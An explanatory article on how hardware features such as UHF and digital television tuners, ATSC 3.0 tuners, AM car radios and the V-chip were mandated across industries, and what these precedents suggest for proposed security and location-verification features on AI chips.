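# How hardware features were mandated across whole industries, and what the precedents mean for AI chips

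## What does it take to put a hardware feature in every maker's product?

A hardware mandate is a public or private rule that requires every maker in a market to build a stated capability into its product. Governments have used such rules to put tuners in television sets, wiretap functions in telephone switches and emergency-call units in cars. Private companies have used them to spread copy protection and security chips. The same idea now comes up for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a security module on every high-performance AI chip built for data centres.

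A hardware feature that some buyers want to avoid needs uniform adoption to matter, meaning that every maker selling in the market fits it. If only one vendor fits the feature, buyers who dislike it will buy from a rival, and it will end up mostly in the machines of people who had no reason to avoid it.

AI chips are processors specialised for doing many arithmetic operations in parallel. The largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By late 2025 these five had shipped roughly 20 million chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power in use. Most of these companies only design their chips and leave the manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that makes nearly all of the world's supply. US export controls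 restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain, and it made about 6% of the chips in 2025. Google built its chips, called TPUs, primarily for its own data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* treats Google as their only direct customer until it sold to outside companies in 2026. A rule that applied only at the moment of sale would have missed most of them. The list of designers can also grow, and Epoch AI now tracks Cambricon, another Chinese company.

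### Four outcomes

Makers can fit a feature that does not work, a working feature can go unused, and a feature that people use can still fail to achieve its purpose. With seat belts, for example, the carmaker fits the belt, the belt works if it holds in a crash, the passenger uses it by buckling it, and it achieves its purpose if fewer people die. A law addressed to carmakers ensures that belts are fitted and, if it comes with tests, that they work, but it does not ensure that passengers buckle them.

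The same distinctions apply to location verification, a feature that several authors want on AI chips. It checks that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version in which servers in known places send the chip a short signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

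Makers have installed a location check once every chip carries the keys and code to answer a server's query. The check works only if nobody can forge the answer, and CNAS warns that makers do not usually design commercial security hardware to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. An authority must also run the servers and follow up on chips that answer late or not at all. The check is meant to reduce smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at the same rate, the check would have achieved very little, even if every new chip had it.

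The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory accesses and data traffic, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that engineers could adapt them for governance. But the same paper cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms at low technological readiness because nobody has a functional prototype.

A feature may be installed but left unused on purpose. CNAS suggests that regulators could mandate the security features it proposes and leave them idle until they are needed. Outsiders would then find it hard to judge whether the mandate was working, since an unused feature may have failed or may be held in reserve.

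### The vocabulary of mandates

Regulators have a settled set of terms for how tightly a rule ties the makers' hands, and for who checks that they obey.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Fixes the result and leaves the technology open | A car must stop within a set distance, whatever brakes it has |
| Design standard | Prescribes the technology or component itself | A household appliance must have a plug with pins of a set size and shape |
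| Type approval | An authority certifies a product design before makers may sell or register units of it | Officials pass a new motorcycle model before the first one goes on the road |
| Self-certification | The maker declares that its product meets the rule, with no prior test by an authority | A European lamp maker puts the CE mark on its own lamps |
| Safe harbour | A published standard that counts as compliance with a broader legal duty | The law says stairs must be safe, and a builder who follows the official guide on handrails has complied |
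| Market-access condition | A requirement that a product must meet before anyone may sell, import, register, connect or license it | The registry refuses a new car that has no seat belts |

One rule often combines several of these. A country may refuse to register a car (market-access condition) until an authority has certified the model (type approval) against a required stopping distance (performance standard).

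A design standard is easy to check, because the inspector only has to look for the required part. But it also ties makers to one technology, and AI hardware changes fast. For that reason, CNAS prefers limits with adjustable technical parameters to ones that lock in a single approach for a whole generation of hardware. A performance standard lets engineers find a cheaper way to achieve the required result, but it leads to arguments about whether the product achieves it.

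With a market-access condition, the regulator doesn't have to pursue each maker, because products that fail it can't be sold in that market. The pressure on makers depends on how much they want to sell there. The United States is in a strong position because so much AI hardware goes there. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the country since 2022, compared with about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

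A mandate that covers every maker also has to define the product. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says a rule for AI chips could cover all chips above some performance threshold or single out chips by their intended end use or end user. The paper leaves open whether consumer graphics cards would need an exemption. Any definition gives makers a reason to design products that fall just outside it.

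### Why makers wait for one another

Makers add plenty of security hardware without a mandate when buyers want it. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, ensures that the device runs only legitimate firmware and operating systems, which helps deter theft. Because the owner benefits, Apple can recover the cost through the device's price.

The features that governments mandate tend to lack this property. The maker pays for them, and the benefit goes to someone else, such as the police, the emergency services, the film studios or the public. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that adds a second processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to each AI chip. Besides the expense of the materials, the design would reduce performance, because all the chip's data traffic would pass through the second processor. *Hardware-Level Governance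 of AI Compute* reports that the published literature has not yet addressed how large that reduction would be. Some buyers would also pay to avoid the feature, because somebody else can switch off a chip that needs a valid licence to run.

Suppose, for illustration, that the feature adds 1% to the price of an H100, which Epoch AI puts at $34,000 at release. That is $340 per chip, so a developer ordering 100,000 chips would pay $34 million more to the maker with the feature than to an otherwise equal rival without it. The maker can absorb the $34 million or risk losing the order.

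Let c be the cost of the feature to a maker, s the profit it loses to rivals if it alone adds the feature, and b whatever it gains when the whole industry has the feature, for instance from lighter export controls. A maker that adds the feature alone loses c + s and may gain nothing. Under a common rule, no rival can undercut the others by leaving the feature out, so s disappears and each maker is left with b − c.

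A common rule therefore removes the disadvantage of moving first, but the cost remains. If b is larger than c, every maker is better off under the rule and may even ask for one, though none would have moved first. If b is smaller than c, they will resist the rule even if it affects them all equally. Its effects are rarely quite equal. CNAS expects chip suppliers that can build on existing security work to have a head start in showing compliance, so a mandate that costs the whole industry money can still give some firms an advantage over others.

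A rule also removes s only among the makers it binds. CNAS argues that blanket US export controls give foreign firms an incentive to remove American suppliers from their supply chains. Requiring a feature only in American chips could have the same effect. Older chips without the feature also compete on the second-hand market, and a rule about new products doesn't apply to them.

Two incentives could make the feature worthwhile for a single maker. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce define a set of security features and exempt exported hardware that has them from new restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that companies could also gain from monitoring if it let them segment the market and hold each product to its intended use. Both ideas raise b for a firm acting alone, but neither guarantees that every firm will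 add the feature.

### How fast coverage spreads

Mandates usually apply only to new units and leave the installed base, meaning all units already in use, unchanged. Coverage therefore grows only as new units enter use.

Take first a stock of constant size, of which owners replace a fraction r each year with new units that have the feature. After one year a share 1 − r of the stock is still old, after two years (1 − r)², and so on. The covered share after t years is

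1 − (1 − r)^t.

For a product that lasts about fifteen years, r = 1/15, and the covered share after ten years is 1 − (14/15)^10, or about half. Reaching 90% takes about 33 years. The formula assumes that owners are equally likely to replace old and new units. If they always scrapped the oldest units first, coverage would rise in a straight line, reaching two thirds after ten years and 100% after fifteen. Cars and television sets presumably fall between these two cases.

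Now take a stock that multiplies by g each year, with no retirements. The old units stay in service, but they become a smaller part of a growing total, and the uncovered share after t years is

g^(−t).

With g = 2, the uncovered share is 12.5% after three years. Both formulas are special cases of ((1 − r)/g)^t.

AI chips are close to the second case. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and more recently it put a year's growth in capacity at 2.6 times. Retirements hardly matter at that pace, because the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock even if no chip wears out.

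| Uncovered share after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stock, r = 1/15 | 93% | 87% | 81% | 71% |
| Growing stock, g = 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Growing stock, g = 2.6 | 38% | 15% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Growing stock, g = 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |

These numbers overstate the mandate's reach in several ways. They measure computing power, and old chips remain a larger share of units than of power because each generation is more powerful than the last. Growth may also slow, and to some extent it already has. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity that makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023.

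More important, the number of old chips does not fall when their share does, and some stay useful for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, counts legacy hardware among the practical problems that any chip-level governance scheme has to address.

Delay makes that leftover stock bigger. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware adequately. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year in the meantime, the computing power without the feature would be about 4 times as large after 18 months and about 46 times as large after four years. Once a mandate started, the same growth would quickly reduce the older chips' share of the total.

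Both formulas also assume that every new unit has the feature. If only a share u of new computing power has it, the covered share in the growing case is u(1 − g^(−t)), which never rises above u. If Nvidia alone complied and supplied two thirds of new capacity, about its share of the capacity now in use, coverage would never reach two thirds. It would be lower still if buyers who disliked the feature switched to other makers.

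### The precedents

Nine earlier attempts to bind every maker in a market are relevant to bringing u close to one. They concern television tuners, the V-chip that lets parents block programmes, the "broadcast flag" against copying digital television, wiretap functions in telephone switches, location hardware in phones, emergency-call units in cars, recorders in lorries, copy protection on video links, and the Trusted Platform Module, a security component in PCs. These attempts used different methods and had very different results.

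Of these mandates, only the broadcast flag failed, because the courts struck it down. The copy protection and the PC security component are private mandates. Companies imposed the first through a licence and the second through an operating system's requirements. They are useful precedents because a mandate on AI chips need not come from a legislature.

These nine cases cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new proposal will succeed, because nearly all of them got as far as a binding rule, and ideas that died earlier are missing. The obvious omission is the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials. Opponents of governance features on AI chips are likely to cite it first.

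## How was every television maker made to fit new tuners?

The oldest of the nine precedents concerns television tuners. American television stations broadcast on either very high frequencies (VHF), which had 12 channels, or ultra-high frequencies (UHF), which had 70. During the first decade of television, most sets received only VHF. Stations crowded into that band and left much of UHF empty, according to the history in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 1980 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

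Stations, buyers and television makers each had a good reason to wait. A UHF station reached few viewers because few sets could tune to it, so it attracted little advertising. Buyers had no reason to pay for a UHF tuner when so few stations used the band, and a maker that included one was charging customers for something they hadn't asked for. VHF signals were also stronger, so even viewers with a UHF tuner had reason to prefer VHF channels.

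The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations and allocates frequencies, first tried to solve this without changing television sets. It assigned both VHF and UHF channels to the same towns to give each area as many stations as possible, but licence applicants, advertisers and viewers all preferred VHF. In the late 1950s the FCC turned to "deintermixture", moving every station in certain communities to UHF so that they would compete on equal terms. Few members of Congress supported this policy.

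### The bargain of 1962

Congress passed the All-Channel Receiver Act in 1962, partly to prevent further deintermixture. The Act gave the FCC some power over television sets. Existing stations could hope to keep their channels, and the cost of opening up the UHF band shifted to set makers and their customers.

The Act left it to the FCC to decide whether to require tuners. Section 303(s) of Title 47 of the US Code lets the FCC require that television sets "be capable of adequately receiving all frequencies" that it allocates to television. *47 USC 330* makes such a rule enforceable against every maker. Under subsection (a), nobody may ship a set across state lines, or import one, for sale to the public unless it complies with the FCC's rules. Only carriers that transport sets without trading in them are exempt.

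This is a condition of market access, so it works on foreign makers too. The FCC needs no authority over a factory in Japan if the factory's products can't legally enter the country. Congress later used section 330 for the V-chip as well, and in that case the U.S. Code bans making non-compliant televisions in the United States as well as shipping them.

The makers' recorded objection was to the breadth of the FCC's proposed power. The original bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for all receivers. W. Walter Watts of RCA, a leading set maker, told a House committee that this wording could lead to regulation of receiver design well beyond all-channel tuners. One congressman wanted to be sure that the FCC could not require colour sets, or a certain size of picture tube or speaker. The committee removed the phrase and left the FCC only the power to require that sets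 be "capable of receiving" all channels.

Newton Minow, the FCC's chairman, thought this went too far the other way. He wrote to the Senate that while demand for UHF was low, a few makers might fit a token UHF component to gain a price advantage over more conscientious rivals. Minow saw that a common rule would not stop makers from undercutting one another unless it also set a minimum quality for the feature. He asked for power over only two characteristics of the receiver and promised to seek adequate reception, "not the best possible capability". The Senate added the word "adequately" because of that promise, and the courts later spent a good deal of effort on the word.

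### A tuner could comply and still be poor

The FCC's first quality rule limited the noise that a UHF tuner could add to the picture, which viewers saw as snow. Engineers express this as a noise figure in decibels (dB):

noise figure = 10 × log₁₀(total noise at the output ÷ the part of it that comes from the antenna).

A perfect tuner would add no noise and measure 0 dB. At 3 dB, the total noise is twice the antenna's own contribution. The FCC set the UHF limit at 18 dB, which allows total noise about 63 times the antenna's contribution. VHF tuners of the 1970s measured 6 to 8 dB, or roughly 4 to 6 times. A set could therefore meet the UHF rule and still give a much worse picture on UHF than on VHF.

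The UHF dial could put viewers off a tuner they had already paid for, but the FCC didn't deal with it until 1970, eight years after the Act. That year it required UHF dials that click into place at each channel, which made stations easier to find and cut interference from neighbouring ones. In 1976 it required a UHF antenna on any set that came with a VHF antenna. The FCC's *TV broadcast receivers* rule also called for approximately the same tuning accuracy on both bands.

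Coverage could also grow only gradually, because the Act applied only to new sets. If sets lasted about fifteen years and their number stayed constant, owners would have replaced about half to two thirds of them within ten years of a rule taking effect.

In 1978 the Senate Appropriations Committee found that the intent of the 1962 Act "has not been realized" and told the FCC to draw up a plan for making UHF comparable with VHF. At about that time, a federal appeals court in *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission* described UHF stations as the least profitable part of the television industry, with small audiences, which it attributed partly to inferior reception. Some of the reception problem was due to physics, and no rule about receivers could have fixed it. But a station would have had to quadruple its power to improve reception as much as a tuner with 6 dB less noise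 would, so improving tuners was a promising approach.

### What "adequately" allowed

The Council for UHF Broadcasting, an industry group, petitioned the FCC in 1975 to cut the noise limit from 18 dB to 10 dB in stages. It pointed to quieter European tuners and argued that American makers had been competing on price and neglecting UHF performance. The makers replied that the European designs were worse at rejecting interference, which mattered more in the United States because its 70 UHF channels were packed close together.

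In 1978, the FCC limited tuner noise to 14 dB on all new sets from October 1981 and 12 dB from October 1984, with earlier dates for newly designed models. The makers accepted the 14 dB limit but challenged the 12 dB limit in court.

The D.C. Circuit ruled in their favor. Given what Minow had promised in 1962, it held that the FCC could tighten the standard as technology improved but could not demand a level "not currently attainable with existing technology". The court meant commercially feasible technology, so a single good set in a laboratory would not have been enough. The FCC had conceded in its order that nobody could yet mass-produce a set with a 12 dB noise figure, undiminished resistance to interference and a reasonable price. Engineers could get any two by giving up the third. One FCC engineer had said that reaching 12 dB would mean pulling rabbits out of a hat, and the FCC's chairman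 described the decision as a matter of faith more than fact.

Judge Patricia Wald dissented, and her argument is hard to dismiss. The FCC's staff had examined 621 sets and found that 169 already had a maximum noise level of 12 dB or less. Congress had wanted UHF reception comparable to VHF, she wrote, but the majority's reading let the industry decide how fast to improve. If makers chose to do no research, neither the state of the art nor the legal limit would improve.

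Her view soon gained some support. In November 1982, FCC commissioner James Quello backed a new proposal for 12 dB (*Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, 1982). He said the makers themselves had since clearly demonstrated that the figure was well within the state of the art. The court may still have read the statute correctly, because a forecast can come true even if Congress never authorised anyone to rely on it. But on Quello's account, many of the makers could have met the deadline they had escaped.

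### The digital tuner order of 2002

Forty years after the Act, the FCC applied it to digital television. Digital broadcasting lets a station send up to four programmes in the space of one analogue channel, and lets stations use neighbouring channels without interfering with each other. The government could then reassign the frequencies left over. Congress set the end of 2006 as the date for ending analogue broadcasts, with an exception for any market in which 15% or more of households could not yet receive digital programmes. If enough households still relied on older sets, they could therefore delay the switch.

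The FCC at first expected buyers to demand digital tuners without any rule, but in 2001 Americans bought only about 200,000, enough for 0.2% of the country's 105 million television households. The FCC concluded that it was facing the UHF problem again, with viewers waiting for programmes and broadcasters waiting for viewers. On 8 August 2002 it voted three to one to require digital tuners in new sets, TWICE reported.

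Its schedule began with the largest screens, presumably because a tuner adds proportionally least to the price of an expensive set.

| Deadline in the 2002 order | New equipment that had to include a digital tuner |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2004 | Half of sets of 36 inches or more |
| 1 July 2005 | All sets of 36 inches or more, and half of those from 25 to 36 inches |
| 1 July 2006 | All sets from 25 to 36 inches |
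| 1 July 2007 | All sets from 13 to 24 inches, and video recorders and other devices that receive broadcasts |

The 50% steps applied to each manufacturer separately (TV Technology, *CEA Takes Tuner Mandate to Court*), so no company could rely on its competitors to meet them.

Makers and broadcasters estimated that the tuners would initially cost $169 to $250 per set, but they disagreed widely about later costs. For 2007, consultants working for the broadcasters predicted $16, and three manufacturers predicted $50 to $75. The Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), the makers' trade body, estimated $200 and expected no reduction for the foreseeable future. The FCC rejected both extremes and settled on $50 to $75. It reasoned that the mandate would lower the price because makers would produce far more tuners.

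The CEA sued. It argued that Congress had been thinking only of UHF in 1962, that 85% of households had cable or satellite service and would pay for a part they'd never use, and that the FCC had hardly examined the cost figures. The D.C. Circuit rejected all three arguments in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003). UHF had prompted the Act, but Congress had written "all frequencies", and the judges applied those words as written. They called the FCC's cost analysis "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but upheld it because the FCC was predicting prices for a new technology and the makers had offered no evidence for their $200 figure.

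The court said that the Act by its nature lets the FCC impose costs on consumers for features they do not want, such as the tuners. A cable subscriber who objected could buy a monitor, a screen that cannot receive broadcasts, because the Act did not cover monitors. Makers could therefore legally sell screens without tuners, but only to people willing to give up the antenna.

Under the 1980 and 2003 rulings, the FCC could require a new kind of tuner that already existed but few people were buying, but not a better tuner than the industry knew how to make at a reasonable price. In both cases it was acting under a statute about receivers. It had no such statute for the broadcast flag, which the same court, the D.C. Circuit, struck down in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005).

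A ban on shipment and import does little about sets already in shops, so the FCC relied on disclosure for those. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, anyone who displays or offers for sale or rent a set that cannot receive digital signals must put a "Consumer Alert" sign near it. This made retailers directly responsible for how they sold the leftover analogue sets, a duty the 1962 Act had not placed on them.

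### The fight over ATSC 3.0

The argument is now happening for a third time. Broadcasters want to replace the current digital standard, ATSC 1.0, with ATSC 3.0, which they market as NextGen TV. In October 2025 the FCC proposed letting stations stop transmitting in both standards, and it is considering whether to require ATSC 3.0 tuners in new sets. Its existing tuner rule covers only ATSC 1.0 channels, so manufacturers can leave the new tuner out.

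The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) wants the tuner requirement to take effect 12 months after an FCC order. According to NewscastStudio's *NAB pushes FCC for date-certain end to ATSC 1.0* (2026), NAB justifies this timing by saying that makers now redesign their sets every year. It also says that more than 14 million ATSC 3.0 televisions have already been sold. NAB has proposed shutting down the old signals in February 2028 in the 55 largest markets and in February 2030 elsewhere. Nexstar, a station group that has spent about $23 million converting 90 stations, describes a "cycle of hesitation" in which makers and broadcasters each wait for the other.

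The makers' association, since renamed the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), wants the transition to stay voluntary. According to NewscastStudio's *CTA urges FCC to reject ATSC 3.0 tuner mandate in new filing* (2026), it told the FCC that just over 18% of television households had a set that could receive broadcasts over the air, so more than 80% would pay for a tuner they don't use. It also found in a retail search that 55-inch sets averaged $600 with ATSC 3.0 and $520 without. The $80 gap probably overstates the tuner's cost, because makers tend to put new features in their better models first, but CTA does list real expenses, including patent licences and extra processing power.

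If a mandate comes anyway, CTA wants makers to have at least 36 months to comply. The 2002 order gave them about 23 months before the first deadline and almost five years before the last. NAB's proposal of 12 months for every set would therefore be much harsher than the precedent it relies on.

The economics of television sets have also changed since 2002. NewscastStudio's *Major station groups push for mandatory ATSC 3.0 transition date* (2026) reports a claim by Gray Media, another station group, that some makers now sell sets at a loss and earn the money back from advertising and viewer data. Such a maker has to pay for a good tuner and then loses revenue whenever the owner watches a broadcast instead of a streaming service. Gray has an obvious interest in making this claim, but if it is right, falling tuner prices alone will not persuade these makers to include tuners, and they will have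 reason to hide the antenna channels deep in a menu.

NAB says some of them already do this. It argues that "adequately receiving" should cover whether viewers can find broadcast channels, as well as the electronics that receive them. The click-stop dials of 1970 are a fair precedent, because the FCC regulated how people tuned their sets then too. But the 1980 ruling interpreted the term narrowly and stressed the FCC's assurance to Congress that it would stay out of receiver design in general.

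CTA also argues that such a sweeping mandate is a question for Congress. The 2003 decision favours the broadcasters on this point, because the judges found that the Act's language plainly allowed the FCC's reading. But they also worked under a doctrine that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the FCC would have to defend a new order without it.

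The matter was still open in the autumn of 2026. In late October, Sinclair, a large station owner, was urging the FCC to adopt the next-generation TV standard (Mathur-Ashton, *Sinclair Pushes FCC To Adopt Next-Gen TV Standard*, 2026). A week later, low-power stations asked the FCC not to impose a federal shutdown date on them (Cole, *Low-Power Stations Resist Sinclair Call For ATSC Mandate*, 2026).

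### AM radio in every car

Congress is considering a receiver mandate for AM radio, which carmakers are removing. Tesla began dropping it in 2020, blaming interference from its electric motors. TechRadar's *US carmakers could soon be forced to offer AM radio for free* lists Volvo, BMW, Polestar and Rivian among the companies that later dropped it in favour of streaming. The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would direct the federal road safety regulator to require AM reception in new cars at no extra charge. The House passed it by voice vote on 15 September 2026.

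Supporters say AM radio still reaches drivers in an emergency when mobile phones and the internet fail, while critics object to the government dictating equipment to carmakers, according to *House Passes Bill to Keep AM Radio in Every Vehicle* (2026) by WJR, itself an AM station. Hughes's *Baseball Fans Rejoice, AM Radio For Every Vehicle Act Passes House* (2026) reports that carmakers also dispute that AM radio is still relevant.

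The bill has an easier starting point than the 1962 Act did, because the stations already exist and most cars still have the receiver. TechRadar cites a budget office estimate that makers would have to change the radio equipment in about 2 to 2.5 million vehicles a year, so most new cars would stay as they are. Nearly all of the burden would fall on electric cars, whose motors can interfere with AM reception. Unless the regulator also sets a standard for how well the radio must work, makers could comply with one that buzzes whenever the motor runs, the kind of token receiver Minow warned about with UHF.

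The Senate can pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection would block that route. Coats (2026) reported in *Grassley Maps The AM Act's Hopes To Pass Through Senate* that, according to Senator Chuck Grassley, supporters would then try to attach it to year-end legislation. The bill had still not passed on 12 November, and Coats (2026) wrote in *Radio Races Capitol Hill's Lame Duck Clock to Pass AM Act* that NAB saw a chance of passage in the weeks before the new Congress takes over.

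## Why was the V-chip in every television and used in few homes?

The V-chip is a function in a television set that lets parents block programmes by their rating. The United States has required it in nearly all new sets since 2000, and manufacturers have complied. But only 7% of parents had used it by 2001, and 16% by 2006. A parent has to find, program and lock the V-chip before it does anything, whereas viewers could benefit from a mandated tuner just by changing the channel.

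### How a set blocks a programme

The broadcaster sends a short code with each rated programme. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), analogue television carried the code on line 21 of the signal, outside the visible picture. Digital broadcasts carry it as data. A parent chooses which ratings to block in the set's menu and protects the choice with a password. The set then blanks the picture when an incoming code matches a blocked rating.

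The six age ratings are TV-Y (all children) and TV-Y7 (seven and over) for children's programmes, and TV-G, TV-PG, TV-14 and TV-MA (mature audiences) for other programmes. Letters give the reason for a rating, such as V for violence, L for strong language and D for suggestive dialogue. *Joint Comments* (2009), from the trade associations of the broadcasters, cable companies and film studios (NAB, NCTA and MPAA), explains that blocking a rating also blocks the higher ones, so a parent who blocks TV-PG also blocks TV-14 and TV-MA.

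A television can block only rated programmes, and news and sport carry no ratings. The system depended on manufacturers fitting the chip, broadcasters rating their programmes honestly and parents switching the blocking on, but the law compelled only the manufacturers.

### A duty for makers and pressure on broadcasters

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the FCC to mandate blocking technology in every television with a screen of 13 inches or more, and Congress enforced this with the same kind of ban on shipment and import that it had used for tuners. The FCC's rule took effect in stages, exempting sets made before July 1999 and covering all new sets of the required size from 1 January 2000. It also applied to personal computers that receive television and to digital receivers sold without a screen, so a maker couldn't avoid the rule by calling its product something else.

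Congress found that parents should have tools that "allow them easily to block" programmes, according to the Federal Register (1998). But the binding clause requires manufacturers only to include a feature "designed to enable viewers to block" them, and a badly designed menu can meet that requirement.

Congress gave the television industry a year to produce a voluntary rating system acceptable to the FCC, which could otherwise draw up its own. The law did not order broadcasters to rate their programmes. Compelling them to label their own programmes raises a free-speech problem that requiring manufacturers to install a part does not.

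Many in the industry opposed the V-chip because they feared losing viewers and advertising. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011), political pressure changed their position. Executives met President Clinton on 29 February 1996 and agreed to develop ratings. Their first system, announced that December, rated programmes only by age. Critics wanted to know why a programme had its rating, so most of the industry added the content letters in 1997. The FCC approved the revised ratings and the chip's technical standards on 12 March 1998.

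Because the ratings were voluntary, networks could use them selectively. In February 2000 an FCC task force found that most networks were transmitting ratings, but NBC and Black Entertainment Television left out the content letters. A V-chip set to block only programmes marked V would have let through a violent show on NBC.

Networks also had a reason to rate their own programmes leniently. In its 2007 report on television violence, the FCC cited an economist's finding that programmes with more restrictive ratings earned less from advertising. It also cited a 2002 study in which 68% of prime-time network shows without an L label contained adult language. In a 2001 survey, only 24% of parents knew that the industry assigned the ratings, and 34% thought an independent board did.

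### The Philadelphia experiment

The best evidence on what families did with the chip comes from an experiment by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, described in Jordan and Woodard's *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use*. Researchers recruited families in the Philadelphia area with children aged 7 to 10 and followed them from November 1999 to November 2000. They randomly assigned 150 families to three groups and disguised the study's purpose, which only 11% of parents guessed.

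| Group | Families | What the researchers provided | Tried the V-chip within a year | Had it on at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High information | 58 | A 27-inch set with a V-chip, a lesson in programming it and an explanation of the ratings | 36% | 10% |
| Low information | 52 | The same set and a quick tour of its features, including the parental controls menu | 23% | 6% |
| Control | 40 | Money | 0% | 0% |

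Of the 110 families who received a set with a V-chip, 33 (30%) tried the chip. Ten of them never got it to work, 14 got it working and then turned it off, and nine (8% of the 110) had it on at the last visit. In the control group, five families bought a set with a V-chip on their own. Two of them realised it had the chip, and none used it.

Jordan and Woodard call the effect of training significant, but the two groups that received sets are too small to support that firmly. The percentages correspond to 21 of 58 trained families and 12 of 52 untrained ones trying the chip. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that if training made no difference, a gap this large would still appear in about one such experiment in eight. Training probably helped, but nearly two thirds of the trained families never tried the chip.

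The device was hard to find and set. Over a third of the families with new sets said their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them in their own homes that it could. To program it, a parent had to get through at least five menus before they disappeared from the screen. The last step was to lock the settings with a password. Several families missed this step and didn't realise that their work had been useless. Only 27% of mothers felt able to block violent TV-MA programmes when the researchers asked them to.

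The ratings were also hard to understand. Only seven of the 110 mothers could name any of the ratings for children's programmes, and only five knew what the D label meant.

But some families would not have used the chip even with better menus. Of the families who never tried it, 32% said they didn't need it and another 23% said they trusted their children to choose.

The researchers then visited 28 of the families at home, programmed the chip as the parents wished and asked them to leave it on for a month. Afterwards the mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10. Sixteen said they were very likely to keep using it, seven somewhat likely and two not at all likely. We can't infer from this how all parents would behave, because these mothers had agreed to take part and might not have followed through on their stated plans. But it does suggest that many more families would have accepted the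 V-chip if somebody else had set it up.

But it had little effect on what their children watched. Most families blocked only TV-14 or TV-MA programmes, which generally weren't the children's favourites. Mothers valued it mainly as protection against what a child might come across while changing channels. Several pointed out that a determined child could use another set, since the average family had four. They also complained that the chip didn't block advertisements, trailers or news.

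### One survey, several verdicts

The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, surveyed parents across the country about the V-chip twice. *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) surveyed 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17 by telephone, and *Parents, Media and Public Policy* (2004) surveyed 1,001 parents. The share who had ever used the chip depends heavily on which parents one counts.

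| Share who had used the V-chip | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Of all parents | 7% | 15% |
| Of parents who had bought a set since January 2000 | 17% | 20% |
| Of parents who knew they had a V-chip | 36% | 42% |

The Congressional Research Service attributes both the 15% and 42% figures to Kaiser's 2007 survey, and others have repeated this. But the FCC's citation shows that the 15% figure comes from 2004. The 2007 report gave a figure of 16% of all parents.

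In 2001, 93% of parents had not used the V-chip, but over a third of those who knew they had one had used it. The first figure is the better measure of how many families the policy had reached. The second says more about the chip's appeal to parents who know about it, though it overstates that appeal somewhat, because parents who wanted to block programmes were more likely to find out that they could.

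The figures are connected by a simple product:

share of all parents who use it = share who own it × share of owners who know × share of those who use it.

This gives about 7% for 2001 (40% × 47% × 36%) and about 15% for 2004 (74% × 47% × 42%). Most of the growth in use therefore came from people replacing their old televisions. The share of owners who knew their television had a V-chip stayed at 47%, although survey error could hide a small change.

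Awareness of the V-chip was low, plausibly because makers had to include it but had no reason to advertise it. As Victoria Rideout, who directed Kaiser's media research, said in the Los Angeles Times (2001), "no one stands to profit from it and from marketing it."

Counting households without children makes the rate of use look even lower. In March 2007 the Parents Television Council, which campaigns against violence and sex on television, publicised a poll in which 88% of respondents had not used a V-chip or cable box controls in the previous week. The council called the industry's education campaign a failure. A blog post, *distorting numbers in the debate over parental controls* (2007), criticised how the poll was conducted but conceded that use would still be quite low in homes with children. About two thirds of American households have no children under 18, so if 15% of parents use the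 chip and nobody else does, about 5% of all households use it.

Asking about the past week could also miss some users, because a V-chip keeps working once someone has set it. A parent who programmed it in January might well say in March that they hadn't used it that week.

### Is a rarely used option a failure?

The industry groups NAB, NCTA and MPAA told the FCC in 2009 that the V-chip was only one of many ways for parents to supervise viewing. Others included house rules, a television in a shared room and controls in the cable box. Among parents who had used the chip, 89% found it useful. Two thirds of parents said they closely monitored their children's media use anyway.

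Among parents in Kaiser's 2001 survey who knew they had a V-chip but had never programmed it, 51% said the main reason was that an adult was usually nearby, 25% said they trusted their children, and only 7% said it seemed too time-consuming. This group was just 92 people, and it excludes the larger number who didn't know they had the chip.

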